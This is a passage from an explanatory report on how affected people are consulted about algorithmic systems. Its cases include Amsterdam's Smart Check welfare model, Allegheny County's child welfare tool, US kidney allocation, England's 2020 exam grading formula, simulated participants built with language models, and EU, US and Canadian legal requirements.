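Influence over a design also matters less if nobody uses the result. The study at Jobindex ended before anyone had changed the live system, and the food charity in Pittsburgh adopted a ranking tool but apparently not the voting. This seems to be common. For *Come to us first*, Lin, Karusala and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people from non-profits, international organisations and government services about 14 partnerships with AI teams. Only two of the partnerships had produced a tool in real use: a chatbot that answers farmers' questions, and a platform that helps government agencies detect misinformation during elections. Some of the others were still under way.

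Several projects ended because the AI team had other priorities. A company stopped providing technical support when a year's funding ran out. Universities tended to move on after publishing a paper. Another company wanted to sell its existing software, but its partner needed it adapted. One organisation worked with a university on a model for Indigenous languages and measured success by how many people in the community used it. The project produced publications, but the community didn't adopt the model.

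In both successful projects, the organisation had approached the AI team with a specific need, co-led the work and got training for its own staff. Lin and colleagues recommend all three practices, which are sensible, but two successes are too few to show that the practices caused them. Other organisations that started projects to meet a specific need still didn't get a working tool. The partners were also not necessarily the people the systems would affect. A non-profit that speaks for refugees, for example, may know them well but want different things than they do.

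Deployment is a reasonable measure of success for an organisation that asked for a tool, but not when participants want the system stopped, as they did in Amsterdam.

### Amsterdam removes age from Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can request bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing an algorithm called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate, hoping to bother fewer people and find more errors. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. They obtained several versions of the model and data on how it had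 scored real applicants.

Smart Check was trained on the results of 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and its design let people see how it reached each score. City officials adopted the fairness criterion that people from different groups should be equally likely to be wrongly flagged, which is close to requiring equal false positive rates.

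In autumn 2021 the team presented its plan to the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 people, including benefit recipients and advocates, who advised the city on work and welfare. Members distrusted the plan from the start. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, lists their main objections. They thought treating year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory, and that the city was invading people's privacy to catch a small number of irregularities. They also worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

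Two more meetings followed. The team cut the number of variables and removed some that could introduce bias, including age. But in a March 2022 letter, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should discontinue it. The council argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It then stopped taking part.

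The city carried on, and when its analysts tested the model in May 2022, applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The model was designed not to use nationality or gender, so other facts about applicants were presumably acting as proxies for them. Age could still have affected the results in the same way after it was removed. Neither the city nor the journalists report how much removing age changed which applications the model flagged.

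The city had also checked its caseworkers' decisions, which few organisations do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers' mistakes showed the opposite pattern, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the Amsterdam team changed how much past cases counted in training, giving less weight to errors by non-Western nationals and more to errors by Western nationals. Suppose investigators had found errors in 40 of 100 applications from non-Western nationals and 25 of 100 from Western nationals. Counting each of those 40 cases as half a case would alone make the rates equal, because the non-Western group would then have the equivalent of 20 errors and 60 clean applications, an error rate of 25%. In tests afterwards, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and the model was better than caseworkers at finding applications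 that needed a closer look.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate advising the city, was not persuaded. He pointed out that making two large groups equal could still leave migrant women worse off than everyone else, and that fixing this could leave migrant women in certain neighbourhoods worse off. The elected city council had no say in any of this and learned about the project in March 2023, just before the pilot.

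### Two accounts of the pilot

Between April and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and an employee also reviewed each one. The city and the journalists disagree about the results.

| Question | The city's account | The journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Did it pick the right applications? | It appeared to do better than the old method | It did no better than caseworkers |
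| Did it spare people an investigation? | It produced fewer false positives | It flagged more people |
| Was it biased? | The analysis was inconclusive | It wrongly flagged women, Dutch nationals and people with children more often |

The first two rows are difficult to reconcile. If the model flagged more people than caseworkers did, and fewer of them wrongly, it must have found more real problems. Suppose caseworkers flag 200 people, 110 wrongly, and the model flags 220, 100 wrongly. The caseworkers are right about 90 people and the model about 120, so the model does better. Both accounts can be true only if they rest on different comparisons. For example, the city may have compared the model with caseworkers' past record, and the journalists may have compared it with the staff who reviewed the same applications during the pilot.

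openresearch.amsterdam gives no figures for the pilot, while the journalists had the city's data and ran their own tests for bias, so their account deserves more weight. A resident who looked the project up would get a third impression. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, a public entry about Smart Check, lists the system as out of use but still presents the claims made before the pilot, including that it treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

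The two accounts agree that the city could not show that Smart Check didn't discriminate, which was the point about bias that mattered for the decision. A pilot of this size was unlikely to show it. If the 1,600 applicants had formed two equal groups, and the algorithm had a 10% chance of wrongly flagging anyone in either group, luck alone would still have produced a gap of two percentage points or more between the groups nearly one time in five. Certainty was impossible with 1,600 applications, and the caseworkers couldn't have met that standard either.

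### Did the Participation Council stop it?

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. According to openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the algorithm's development, and the city council's concerns reflected those of the Participation Council.

The claim is fair for the inputs. The record shows an objection to using age, age was removed, and both accounts attribute the removal to the council's feedback. Nothing suggests that the city was already about to remove age, although it was anxious enough about discrimination that it might have done so anyway.

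The evidence that the council stopped the project is much weaker. The council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, and the city went on to run the pilot. Groot Wassink said he stopped the project because of the risk of discrimination. De Zwart had recommended ending it the month it was stopped, and Dutch politicians had seen an earlier benefits scandal bring down a government. Some of the project team wanted another 12 months of testing. If the pilot had shown no sign of bias, the city would probably have continued despite the same objections about privacy and proportionality. The council's opposition may have made continuing harder to defend, since Groot Wassink later said that other parties would have been right to criticise him. That is still a smaller role than the city gives it.

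Stopping Smart Check also meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, then postponed it several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, said that ending it was "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, didn't dispute that the old process discriminated, as the council had always said.

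She and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems: benefits that rose more slowly than prices, constant demands for paperwork, and officials who treated claimants with suspicion. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. One city council member recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to meet people in person. Amsterdam says it will no longer use AI to evaluate welfare applicants, as the Participation Council asked in 2022. The Participation Council has not existed since 2024.

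### Six meetings in Allegheny County

Participants in Amsterdam made at least one identifiable change. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also says that participants influenced its child welfare tool, but it doesn't name anything they changed. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. It uses more than 100 facts from county records, including mental health services and jail bookings, to give each child a score from 1 to 20. In the original version, staff had to investigate if a child's score for the risk of foster care was 18 or more, unless a supervisor overrode the requirement.

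Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes six meetings about the project. At three early meetings, funders and other outside organisations gave feedback. The county then invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to three open meetings. The document says their feedback "has influenced the project throughout its development" but gives no example.

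The county had hired the consultancy Hornby Zeller Associates to evaluate how it introduced the tool. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) covers the meetings under the heading "Informing External Stakeholders", and informing is a rung below consultation on Arnstein's ladder. The audiences were advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and consumer groups. Most of those interviewed found the presentations informative and encouraging. A family court judge said she couldn't assess the algorithm herself but had confidence in the people presenting it. Someone else noticed that the presentation had not changed in two years.

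Pandey and Saxena analysed these records and found no sign that the families took part. Families appear in the documents only as the people whose data the tool uses, and "community" refers to the professionals who work with them. The consumer groups may be an exception, since some of their members could have been parents, but the evaluation doesn't attribute any request to them.

The county would probably have left race out of the tool even if nobody had come to the meetings. People at the meetings warned that the tool could preserve or worsen racial disparities. But the county already had another reason for this choice, because its researchers had found that race did not significantly improve the tool's accuracy, and administrators made the decision with ethics and legal staff. The county also acknowledges that other inputs, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race.

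Staff had a clearer effect on the tool. Hornby Zeller Associates surveyed the hotline's call screeners twice and found that 72% occasionally saw a score that seemed wrong. The county added a way for them to report such scores. It rebuilt the tool in 2018 and credits the improvements to the evaluations and to experience with the tool. Even so, some screeners said they should have been able to test the tool or help design it before the launch.

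Reaching families would have been possible. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), researchers held seven workshops with 35 people who had personal experience of child protective services, worked in them, or both. The researchers explained how predictive models work and asked participants what they thought of the models. Pandey and Saxena also cite earlier research in which affected families objected to treating poverty as a sign of danger to a child, but they found no official document that recorded this objection, even to reject it.

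Allegheny did more than many public agencies. It commissioned an ethical review before the launch and published two outside evaluations, which made up about a third of the tool's listed cost of $1.19 million. Outsiders can check its claim about participation only because of that openness. The listed costs include nothing for involving the community, although staff may have organised the meetings as part of their normal work. The county's current page on the tool still lists community engagement among the steps that led to it.

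### Kidneys and the value of a year of life

The best evidence that public objections can change a fairness criterion comes from American kidney transplants. There are far more patients than kidneys, so a formula decides who gets the next offer. David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* describes how the transplant community rewrote that formula. According to Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant?* (2022), Robinson argues that input from non-experts can make algorithms more ethical.

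The old formula wasted some of the benefit of transplants. A kidney from a young donor could go to an old patient who would not live long enough to make full use of it, while a young patient got an old kidney and later needed another. In 2003 the non-profit that ran the system began a revision that included several public debates. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) summarises Robinson's account of what followed.

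Early drafts focused on how many extra years of life each transplant would provide. Suppose a kidney would give a 25-year-old 20 more years and a 65-year-old five. A formula that maximises total years gained would give it to the younger patient, however long the older one had waited. A 2008 proposal of this kind would have consistently put younger people ahead.

The next proposal was a compromise that would give the youngest fifth of kidneys to the youngest fifth of patients, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that using age so explicitly violated the Age Discrimination Act. Members of the public objected too. One patient with polycystic kidney disease, which gradually destroys the kidneys, had kept theirs working longer through healthy habits. The proposal would have penalized this patient for taking care of themselves, because they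 would reach the waiting list at an older age and so have a lower priority.

The formula that took effect on December 4, 2014, according to Data & Society, relied less on age and more on waiting time than this proposal did. Here an objection was recorded, and a matching change in who gets a kidney followed. It is unclear whether the objections were necessary, because the government's legal argument might have defeated the proposal by itself. Robinson concludes that public input helped build agreement on a fair process, but that legal and political authorities set the limits. His research included interviews with ten experts, among them the surgeon who had chaired the committee, and people who ran a process may remember it as more open than it was.

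The kidney debate had two features that Allegheny lacked. People could respond to a specific proposal, then see the next version and object again. The organisers also had to settle on some formula, because each kidney has to go to somebody, so the debate was mainly about the fairness criterion. Amsterdam's Participation Council, by contrast, thought that no algorithm should be used at all.

While people argued about age, few paid attention to the territorial boundaries, even though waiting times could be 20 times as long in one territory as in another and wealthier patients could join lists in several places. In 2017 a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung sued, because a lung donated just across the state line in New Jersey would have gone to someone there, even if that person needed it less. The organisation then replaced the fixed territories with circles around each donor's hospital.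 As in Detroit, where a settlement changed how police use facial recognition, a lawsuit brought about a change that public debate had not.

### A vote that nobody has to follow

A later attempt to collect opinions on allocating kidneys was more systematic but has had less effect. The national transplant network wanted to replace its categories of patients with a single score that gave points for priorities such as urgency and waiting time. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people compared eight such priorities in pairs. They might decide, for example, whether a patient who could no longer have dialysis should come before one who had waited 10 to 15 years, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9.

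Software converts these answers into weights. Someone might say that urgency matters three times as much as waiting time, and that waiting time matters three times as much as being near the donor's hospital. If their answers are consistent, urgency matters nine times as much as being nearby, so the weights are in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1, or 69%, 23% and 8%.

Anyone could take part, but 65% of participants were transplant hospital professionals. Patients and their relatives made up 10%, and the general public and others made up 1%, or about four people. The unweighted results therefore lean towards the views of hospital professionals. Larkin also gives a version in which each of the six groups counts equally, but this gives each person in the "general public and others" group roughly 65 times as much influence as a hospital professional. In the overall ranking, urgency came first and being near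 the donor hospital came last.

The kidney committee was free to depart from these results, which it planned to consider along with its own priorities and the legal requirements. The transplant network's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (OPTN, 2023) describes focus groups with patients and "intensive optimization work" with researchers at MIT to fine-tune the weights. By January 2025, according to *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (OPTN, 2025), the committee was adding goals for efficiency. Efficiency had come last in the 2022 exercise, but there it meant only being close to the donor. The newer goals included placing kidneys faster.

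There may be good reasons for each of these changes, since hospitals know things about moving organs that a patient comparing two profiles does not. But after three years of adjustments by experts, it is hard to trace any weight back to what the 431 people said. The project went on hold in July 2025, according to OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), before the new score had been used to allocate any kidneys.

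## Why does consultation so often leave the main decision untouched?

Some consultations are weak because the organisers act in bad faith, but sincere ones also fail when organisers ask too late, ask about too little, ask the wrong people, or have no obligation to those who answer. Several of these causes were present in England's attempt to grade pupils by formula in 2020. The regulator consulted thousands of people, published their answers and gave reasons for its decisions, but the policy was still abandoned within days of the results.

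The formula was a fairly simple statistical model, but *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation's review of the episode, applies the lessons to AI and any other data-driven method of supporting public decisions.

### An exam formula with 89% support

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. These included GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and A levels, which universities use to choose students. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had advised that socially distanced exams were the best option. The government instead directed it to produce grades without exams and to limit grade inflation.

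Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. For each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got, and ranked the pupils. Most of the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. If those grades had stood, the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% to 13.9% in a year. So a model predicted how many of each grade a school would have earned, using the school's past results in the subject and any change from previous years in how well its pupils had done in earlier exams. Exam boards then gave out those grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils.

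Here is an invented class of 20, at a school whose record predicts two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds.

| Place in the rank order | Teacher's grade | Calculated grade |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A | A |
| 3–5 | A | B |
| 6–8 | B | B |
| 9–12 | B | C |
| 13–16 | C | C |
| 17 | C | D |
| 18–20 | D | D |

Eight of the 20 pupils get a lower grade than their teacher gave them. The pupil ranked third can't get an A, however good she is, because the prediction allows only two.

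Ofqual consulted the public from 15 to 29 April, asking 42 questions, and received 12,623 completed responses. *Exceptional arrangements for exam grading and assessment in 2020* (2020) reports that 89% of those who answered agreed with Ofqual's aims for the adjustment, such as giving pupils the grades they would most likely have achieved. A smaller majority, 54%, agreed that emphasising schools' past results was likely to be fairest, and 33% disagreed.

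A-level results came out on 13 August. Exam boards had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, most of them by one grade (Schools Week, *A-level results 2020*, 2020), which affected about 280,000 entries (AOL, *Timeline*, 2020). Pupils burned their results in Parliament Square (CNN, 2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised on 15 August that there would be "no U-turn", but reversed the decision on 17 August. He said the process had produced more inconsistencies than appeals could resolve (Research Professional News, *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*). Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

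### Agreeing with the aims, rejecting the grades

In a written statement to a parliamentary committee that September, Ofqual (2020) said that people can easily believe a policy is fair overall and then change their minds once it affects them personally. This is plausible, because in April nobody knew who would be third in the rank order. The aims were also easy to agree with, since nobody could tell from them who would lose out.

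But pupils' support had fallen well before August. Ofqual published the responses by group, and the table gives the share who agreed with three of its proposals. Year 11 is the final year of GCSEs.

| Proposal | Everyone | Teachers | Parents | Pupils in year 11 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The aims of the adjustment | 89% | 95% | 88% | 83% |
| Emphasising schools' past results | 54% | 56% | 59% | 41% |
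| Not letting pupils challenge their place in the rank order | 50% | 72% | 22% | 15% |

Support among the older pupils was half as high for the rule as for the aims it was meant to achieve, and 50% of them opposed the rule. This suggests that the more specific question better predicted what would happen, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the respondents had chosen to take part and those who protested in August may have been different people. The consultation could have been more specific still by showing pupils a class like the invented one and asking whether the girl in third place should get a B. An employer can do the same by showing job seekers which of the 75 qualified applicants would be rejected under each fairness criterion.

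The protests don't prove that the principle was unfair, because ordinary exams disappoint people too. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) found that overall adjustments were similar across groups, although many people believed they fell mainly on poorer pupils. Better-off pupils had larger cuts at A and A*, and poorer pupils had larger cuts at lower grades. Similar treatment across groups did little to console pupils who had lost university places without sitting an exam.

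### Asking after the decision

The exam consultation began after the government had decided to cancel exams and to moderate teachers' grades. Some respondents asked for socially distanced exams, which Ofqual itself had preferred in March, but it was too late to change the decision.

Budgets also make it harder for consultation to change the main decision. Suppose an employer is about to sign a three-year contract for a hiring tool at €300,000. If job seekers object before it signs, the employer can drop the tool and save the whole sum. A month after the employer has paid, dropping the tool saves nothing and means a manager has to admit to a mistake.

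Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, interviewed 18 people who organise participation in machine-learning projects. The interviewees had started most of the projects themselves. Several liked to begin by showing participants a working model, since few people can picture what a model does until they see one. But starting this way may rule out the answer that the problem doesn't need machine learning, a risk Cooper and Zafiroglu cite from earlier work by Prabhakaran and Martin. Organisers in civil society groups mostly involved people after a system was already in use.

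Organisers can also ask early but offer only the options they are prepared to accept. According to Cooper and Zafiroglu, Robertson and Salehi criticised many projects in 2020 for developing ways to compute people's preferences when they could be making those people co-designers. If a survey lists only three ways to split the 30 offers, for example, nobody can use it to suggest replacing the degree requirement. Some limits are real, since an employer with 30 jobs can't offer 40. But the employer can still say which options it has excluded and why, so that nobody mistakes the most popular option on a short list for what people want.

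### Teachers speaking for pupils

Professionals are easier to consult than the people they serve. The organisers in Cooper and Zafiroglu's study relied heavily on existing contacts and usually gave priority to a system's intended users, such as the doctors who would use a diagnostic tool. One said they were "nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development". Another questioned whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included. An employer who applied that reasoning to a hiring system would consult its recruiters and leave out the applicants.

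The exam consultation shows what can go wrong when one group speaks for another. Teachers know their pupils well and mostly want them to succeed. Yet 72% of teachers agreed that pupils should be unable to challenge their place in the rank order, while 78% of the older pupils disagreed. Teachers may have had good reasons, since moving one pupil up moves another down, and they would have had to defend their rankings to angry families. But a panel of teachers speaking for pupils would have reported the opposite of what most of these pupils wanted. Teachers also outnumbered the older pupils among respondents by four to one, so the overall result, 50% for and 39% against, does not show how many of those pupils objected.

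In Allegheny County, the "community" at meetings about the child welfare tool was mainly professionals, and there isn't even a breakdown like this to show whether families disagreed.

### Judging without the information

Regulators across the United Kingdom did not publish full details of their grading methods before results day. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation, the methods were still in development, and the regulators didn't want to make pupils anxious or affect the grades teachers submitted. The last concern applies to hiring too, because applicants who know a tool's exact weights can write their CVs to suit it.

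Regulators can keep a formula secret and still explain its effects. Where the regulators tested whether the public would accept their methods, they focused on how grades would be calculated, not on what the calculation would do to individuals. Ofqual had evidence about those effects from trying its model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. By that measure, a B counts as accurate for a pupil who would have earned an A. A pupil whose university place depended on the A would use a different measure, but could only ask for one if someone had explained what "accurate" meant.

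### Unpaid time and unanswered comments

Staff attend consultation meetings as part of their jobs, while participants often give up their own time. If 30 job seekers join an unpaid panel and a fifth of those remaining drop out after each meeting, about ten will be left for the sixth. They are likely to be the people with the most free time or a professional interest, so the panel may no longer be a fair cross-section of applicants, even if it began as one.

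The evidence for fatigue is thinner than for the other causes. Pandey and Saxena cite research in which participants spent their own time, money and emotional effort, but their main illustration is the activist Tawana Petty's exhaustion after years of campaigning in Detroit. An organiser who spoke to Cooper and Zafiroglu pointed to another kind of unpaid work, the struggle to get a badly designed system to work for you. Job seekers who rewrite a CV six times to get past a filter learn a lot about that filter, but they usually aren't asked what they learned.

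Most organisations also have no duty to reply. Another organiser said that, in engineering terms, participation is "not traceable". If nobody records which comment led to which change, the organisation can't tell participants what happened to their advice, even if it wants to. Participants then can't know whether the organisation considered and rejected their advice or never read it.

Ofqual replied to objections but left its rule in place. Respondents worried that able pupils would suffer for the poor results of earlier classes. In its published decisions, Ofqual conceded that the model couldn't reflect an individual who would have beaten the prediction. It argued that relying more on teachers' grades would make standards less consistent between schools, and that disappointed pupils could sit an exam in the autumn. Publishing this reasoning let people check it later. In September, Ofqual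 acknowledged that longer school closures and the failure to hold university places had removed the autumn option for many pupils.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena think these explanations overlook how officials record participation. Agencies have to account for what they do, so they record it in forms they can process, such as attendance counts, lists of themes and compliance reports. They choose these categories before anyone speaks. A worry about data security fits them, but a demand not to deploy the system, or a description of what it's like to live under it, does not. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap, and believe that better minutes and longer reports would only filter out the same demands more efficiently.

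They base this on 22 documents from three cases: eight on Allegheny's child welfare tool, seven on facial recognition in Detroit and seven on Oakland's surveillance law. Both researchers coded every document, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They looked at who speaks in each document, which words describe the public's contribution and the reasons for decisions, where the public's views appear, and what is left out. For instance, the county is the only speaker in the passage of Allegheny's FAQ that reports the six meetings. The county's ethical review discusses the use of family data mainly in terms of predictive accuracy, and does not address whether poverty should count as a sign of danger to a child.

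The close reading is persuasive about Allegheny's language but is weaker evidence that record-keeping is what blocks dissent. The objection about poverty came from separate research with affected families, and nothing shows that anyone raised it at the county's meetings. If the families weren't at those meetings, the choice of whom to invite had excluded them before any record was made. In Detroit, Petty's words come from a news report of the council's session, so they can't show what the council's own minutes omitted. In their summary, Pandey and Saxena also list opposition to renewing the contract among the concerns that were documented and the demand for non-deployment among those that were lost, though the two are nearly the same demand.

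Other records do preserve fundamental dissent. Amsterdam's Participation Council told the city in writing to stop Smart Check, but the city went ahead with its pilot. Ofqual printed a comment in which a group of schools called Ofqual's aims "morally indefensible", and it overruled that objection too.

Documents also can't show what officials would have done if nobody had objected. A council that renewed a contract after a protest might otherwise have expanded it. Officials may also have considered an objection before voting against it, though Detroit's council seems to have answered a different objection from the one Petty raised.

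A narrower version of their argument still holds. Nobody has to act on an objection that falls outside the expected categories. A statistician can adjust the model if a respondent says that small schools need special treatment, but a respondent who says that the whole exercise is wrong is presumably counted among the 5% who disagreed with the aims.

Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeatedly failing to respond is itself a harm, because it wears down people's capacity to take part in politics. The worry is reasonable, but a study of documents can't measure this harm.

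### Participation-washing

Sloane and colleagues (2022) warned machine-learning researchers about "participation-washing", in which an organisation takes credit for participation without giving participants much influence or benefit. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that Sloane and colleagues wanted the field to examine every form of inclusion, even passive ones. On that view, people whose old job applications are used to train a hiring tool are taking part in its development, usually without knowing it and with little in return.

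Participation-washing can rely on true statements. An employer that says it consulted 500 applicants may be telling the truth, even if they decided only the wording of the rejection email. The claim means little unless the employer also says what the applicants could have changed.

Accurate figures can mislead in a similar way. In a September 2020 statement defending the exam formula, Ofqual's chair cited the 89% who had supported the aims, but didn't mention that only 54% had supported emphasising past results, or that half of the pupils in year 11 or above had opposed it. Ofqual had published all these figures in May, so it's hard to call this washing, but the chair used agreement with the aims as evidence of support for the approach.

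### Asking a language model instead

Using language models to simulate participants would avoid recruitment, fatigue and unanswered comments. An employer could prompt a model to answer as 500 different job seekers and collect their simulated opinions on a fairness criterion the same afternoon. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, see promise in simulations of this kind. For example, a simulated crowd might reveal a flaw in an evacuation plan before anyone is hurt.

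They are much less confident that the results are accurate. Models tend to stereotype subgroups, so a simulated Dalit applicant or former prisoner may say what others expect such a person to say. Many commercial synthetic-audience products are built for short-term marketing questions and do little to show how uncertain their answers are. A forecast is hard to check when the policy never goes ahead, because there's no outcome to compare it with. For marginalised groups, the historical data that might serve as a check is partly a product of discrimination.

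A simulation should at least predict people's views better than outsiders can guess them. In the British welfare survey, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points on a 100-point scale. An employer that can't show its simulated applicants do better than that has little reason to pay for them. Even perfectly predicting survey answers would not be enough. A model that exactly reproduced what pupils told Ofqual in April 2020 would have predicted 83% support for the aims, and an official relying on it could have been just as surprised in August.

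Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that no one should simulate a population for policy without its participation. They say affected people should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before developers build the model, check its results against their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. An independent party should validate the model, and there should be a record of who made each important choice. These conditions remove much of the saving from simulation, since the organisation still has to recruit real people, though it could then reuse the model to compare many designs.

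The stronger objection applies even if the simulation is accurate. If people have a right to a say in decisions about them, correctly predicting what they would say doesn't satisfy it, just as a good opinion poll can't replace an election. A simulated applicant also can't refuse to take part or complain to a journalist. An employer could even use one to find the smallest concession that would quieten real applicants. Simulation seems most defensible for testing a survey for confusing questions before sending it to people.

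### The case for consultation

Respondents to Ofqual's two-week consultation identified most of the exam formula's weaknesses more than three months before results day, and their warnings were mostly right. They said that results at small schools swing from year to year, that new schools had little history to use, and that pupils at improving schools would be disadvantaged by their schools' past results. One exam board warned that a gap between teachers' estimates and final grades could lead to appeals and public criticism.

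Ofqual acted on some of the feedback. It promised to make the model account for small numbers, and the final version relied more on teachers' grades where a school had few pupils in a subject. Its statisticians would probably have done this anyway. The change also created a problem, because small classes kept more of their teachers' generous grades, which particularly benefited private schools.

A clearer success came before the formal consultation. Ofqual first planned to give grades only to pupils in year 11 or above. Schools and parents pointed out that this would hold back younger pupils who had entered exams early, and Ofqual changed its proposal to include them. Consultation works best on problems like this one, which Ofqual could fix without abandoning the government's policy.

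Making the exam consultation binding would not have stopped the formula, because 54% of respondents supported emphasising past results. The respondents were also volunteers who, Ofqual says, don't necessarily represent the public, and more than 70 of them sent identical comments about a single school. An elected politician withdrew the formula four days after the results came out, under pressure from people who could vote or would soon be able to.

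It can also be right to overrule an objection. Ofqual moderated teachers' grades because a pupil with a strict teacher would otherwise lose out to one with a generous teacher. When the government gave in to the protests, it accepted that unfairness, and Ofqual warned that the next year's applicants would have to compete with people holding the new grades. The people who stood to lose from the reversal were not among the protesters in Parliament Square.

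This defence relies on a decision-maker who can be held to account, so it is much weaker for private hiring. Job seekers can't vote an employer out, and they can't easily discover that they share a complaint. The exam pupils got their results on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected, and by the weekend the unfairness was national news. A hiring tool rejects people one at a time, usually without explanation, and each may assume that somebody else was better qualified.

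## What gives affected people more power than consultation, and at what cost?

Job seekers have little power over an employer unless someone can make it listen to them. A legal duty to consult gives them a chance to speak. A duty to respond obliges the employer to consider what they said, and perhaps to explain why it disagreed. A right to block stops the employer from going ahead without their consent. Most laws on AI contain a weak duty to consult, and hardly any give job seekers a right to block.

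### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats hiring tools, and many tools that police and courts use, as high-risk. Under Article 27, some deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026. The deployer must list the groups the system is likely to affect and the specific harms they risk. It must also describe its human oversight and its plans for handling harm and complaints, then send the results to a national regulator.

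Article 27 doesn't require the deployer to speak to any of the people on its list. The idea of consulting them appears only in one of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but impose no duties. *Recital 96* says deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations "where appropriate".

Most private employers don't have to do the assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A city that screens applicants with a hiring tool would have to assess it, but a supermarket chain with the same tool would only have to tell applicants that it was using it, which is the "informing" rung of Arnstein's ladder.

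Even these duties have not started. They were due in August 2026, but the amending regulation that the European Union adopted on 8 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for hiring, criminal justice and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. A hiring tool already on the market in December 2027 can stay outside the rules until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, objected in *AI Omnibus* that lawmakers had made these changes without a proper impact assessment or public consultation.

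The EU's AI Office must also produce a questionnaire to help deployers with the assessment. *Proposing PaFRIA*, which sets out a participatory version of the assessment, noted that no official template existed when it was written. The wording could matter a good deal. If the form includes questions about whom the deployer consulted and what it changed as a result, the regulator will at least be able to see when they are left blank. Deployers could use the help, since the EU's fundamental rights agency reports that many organisations developing, selling or using high-risk AI don't know how to assess these risks systematically (FRA, 2025).

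An older law applies more widely to private hiring. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must assess it and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. In 2017, European regulators added in guidance that the organisation should record its reasons if it goes against those views or decides not to ask for them. This is close to a duty to respond, but the organisation can keep the record private.

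In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) trace the weakness of legal requirements for participation to an odd alliance between campaigners and regulators. Campaigners for racial justice and community control wanted affected groups to have a say, while regulators were moving towards risk management, which sets vague goals and leaves the details to each organisation. Both support participation, but the resulting laws tend to treat it as a way to manage a system's risks, without letting affected people reject the system.

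North American rules for governments' own AI follow the same pattern. In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office covers federal AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Under it, agencies should seek feedback from end users and the public where appropriate. The memo it replaced specifically directed agencies to consult affected communities. Neither memo applies to private employers or to the state courts that handle most American criminal cases.

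Canada's directive on automated decisions requires federal departments to publish an impact assessment before they use a system. The assessment includes questions about consultation inside and outside government, and the answers earn points for reducing risk. A department with at least 80% of the available points can cut its impact score by 15%. This would lower a score of 55% to about 47%, moving the system from the third of four impact levels to the second, where the safeguards are lighter. Consultation can therefore help a department justify fewer protections, whatever the people it consulted thought of the system.

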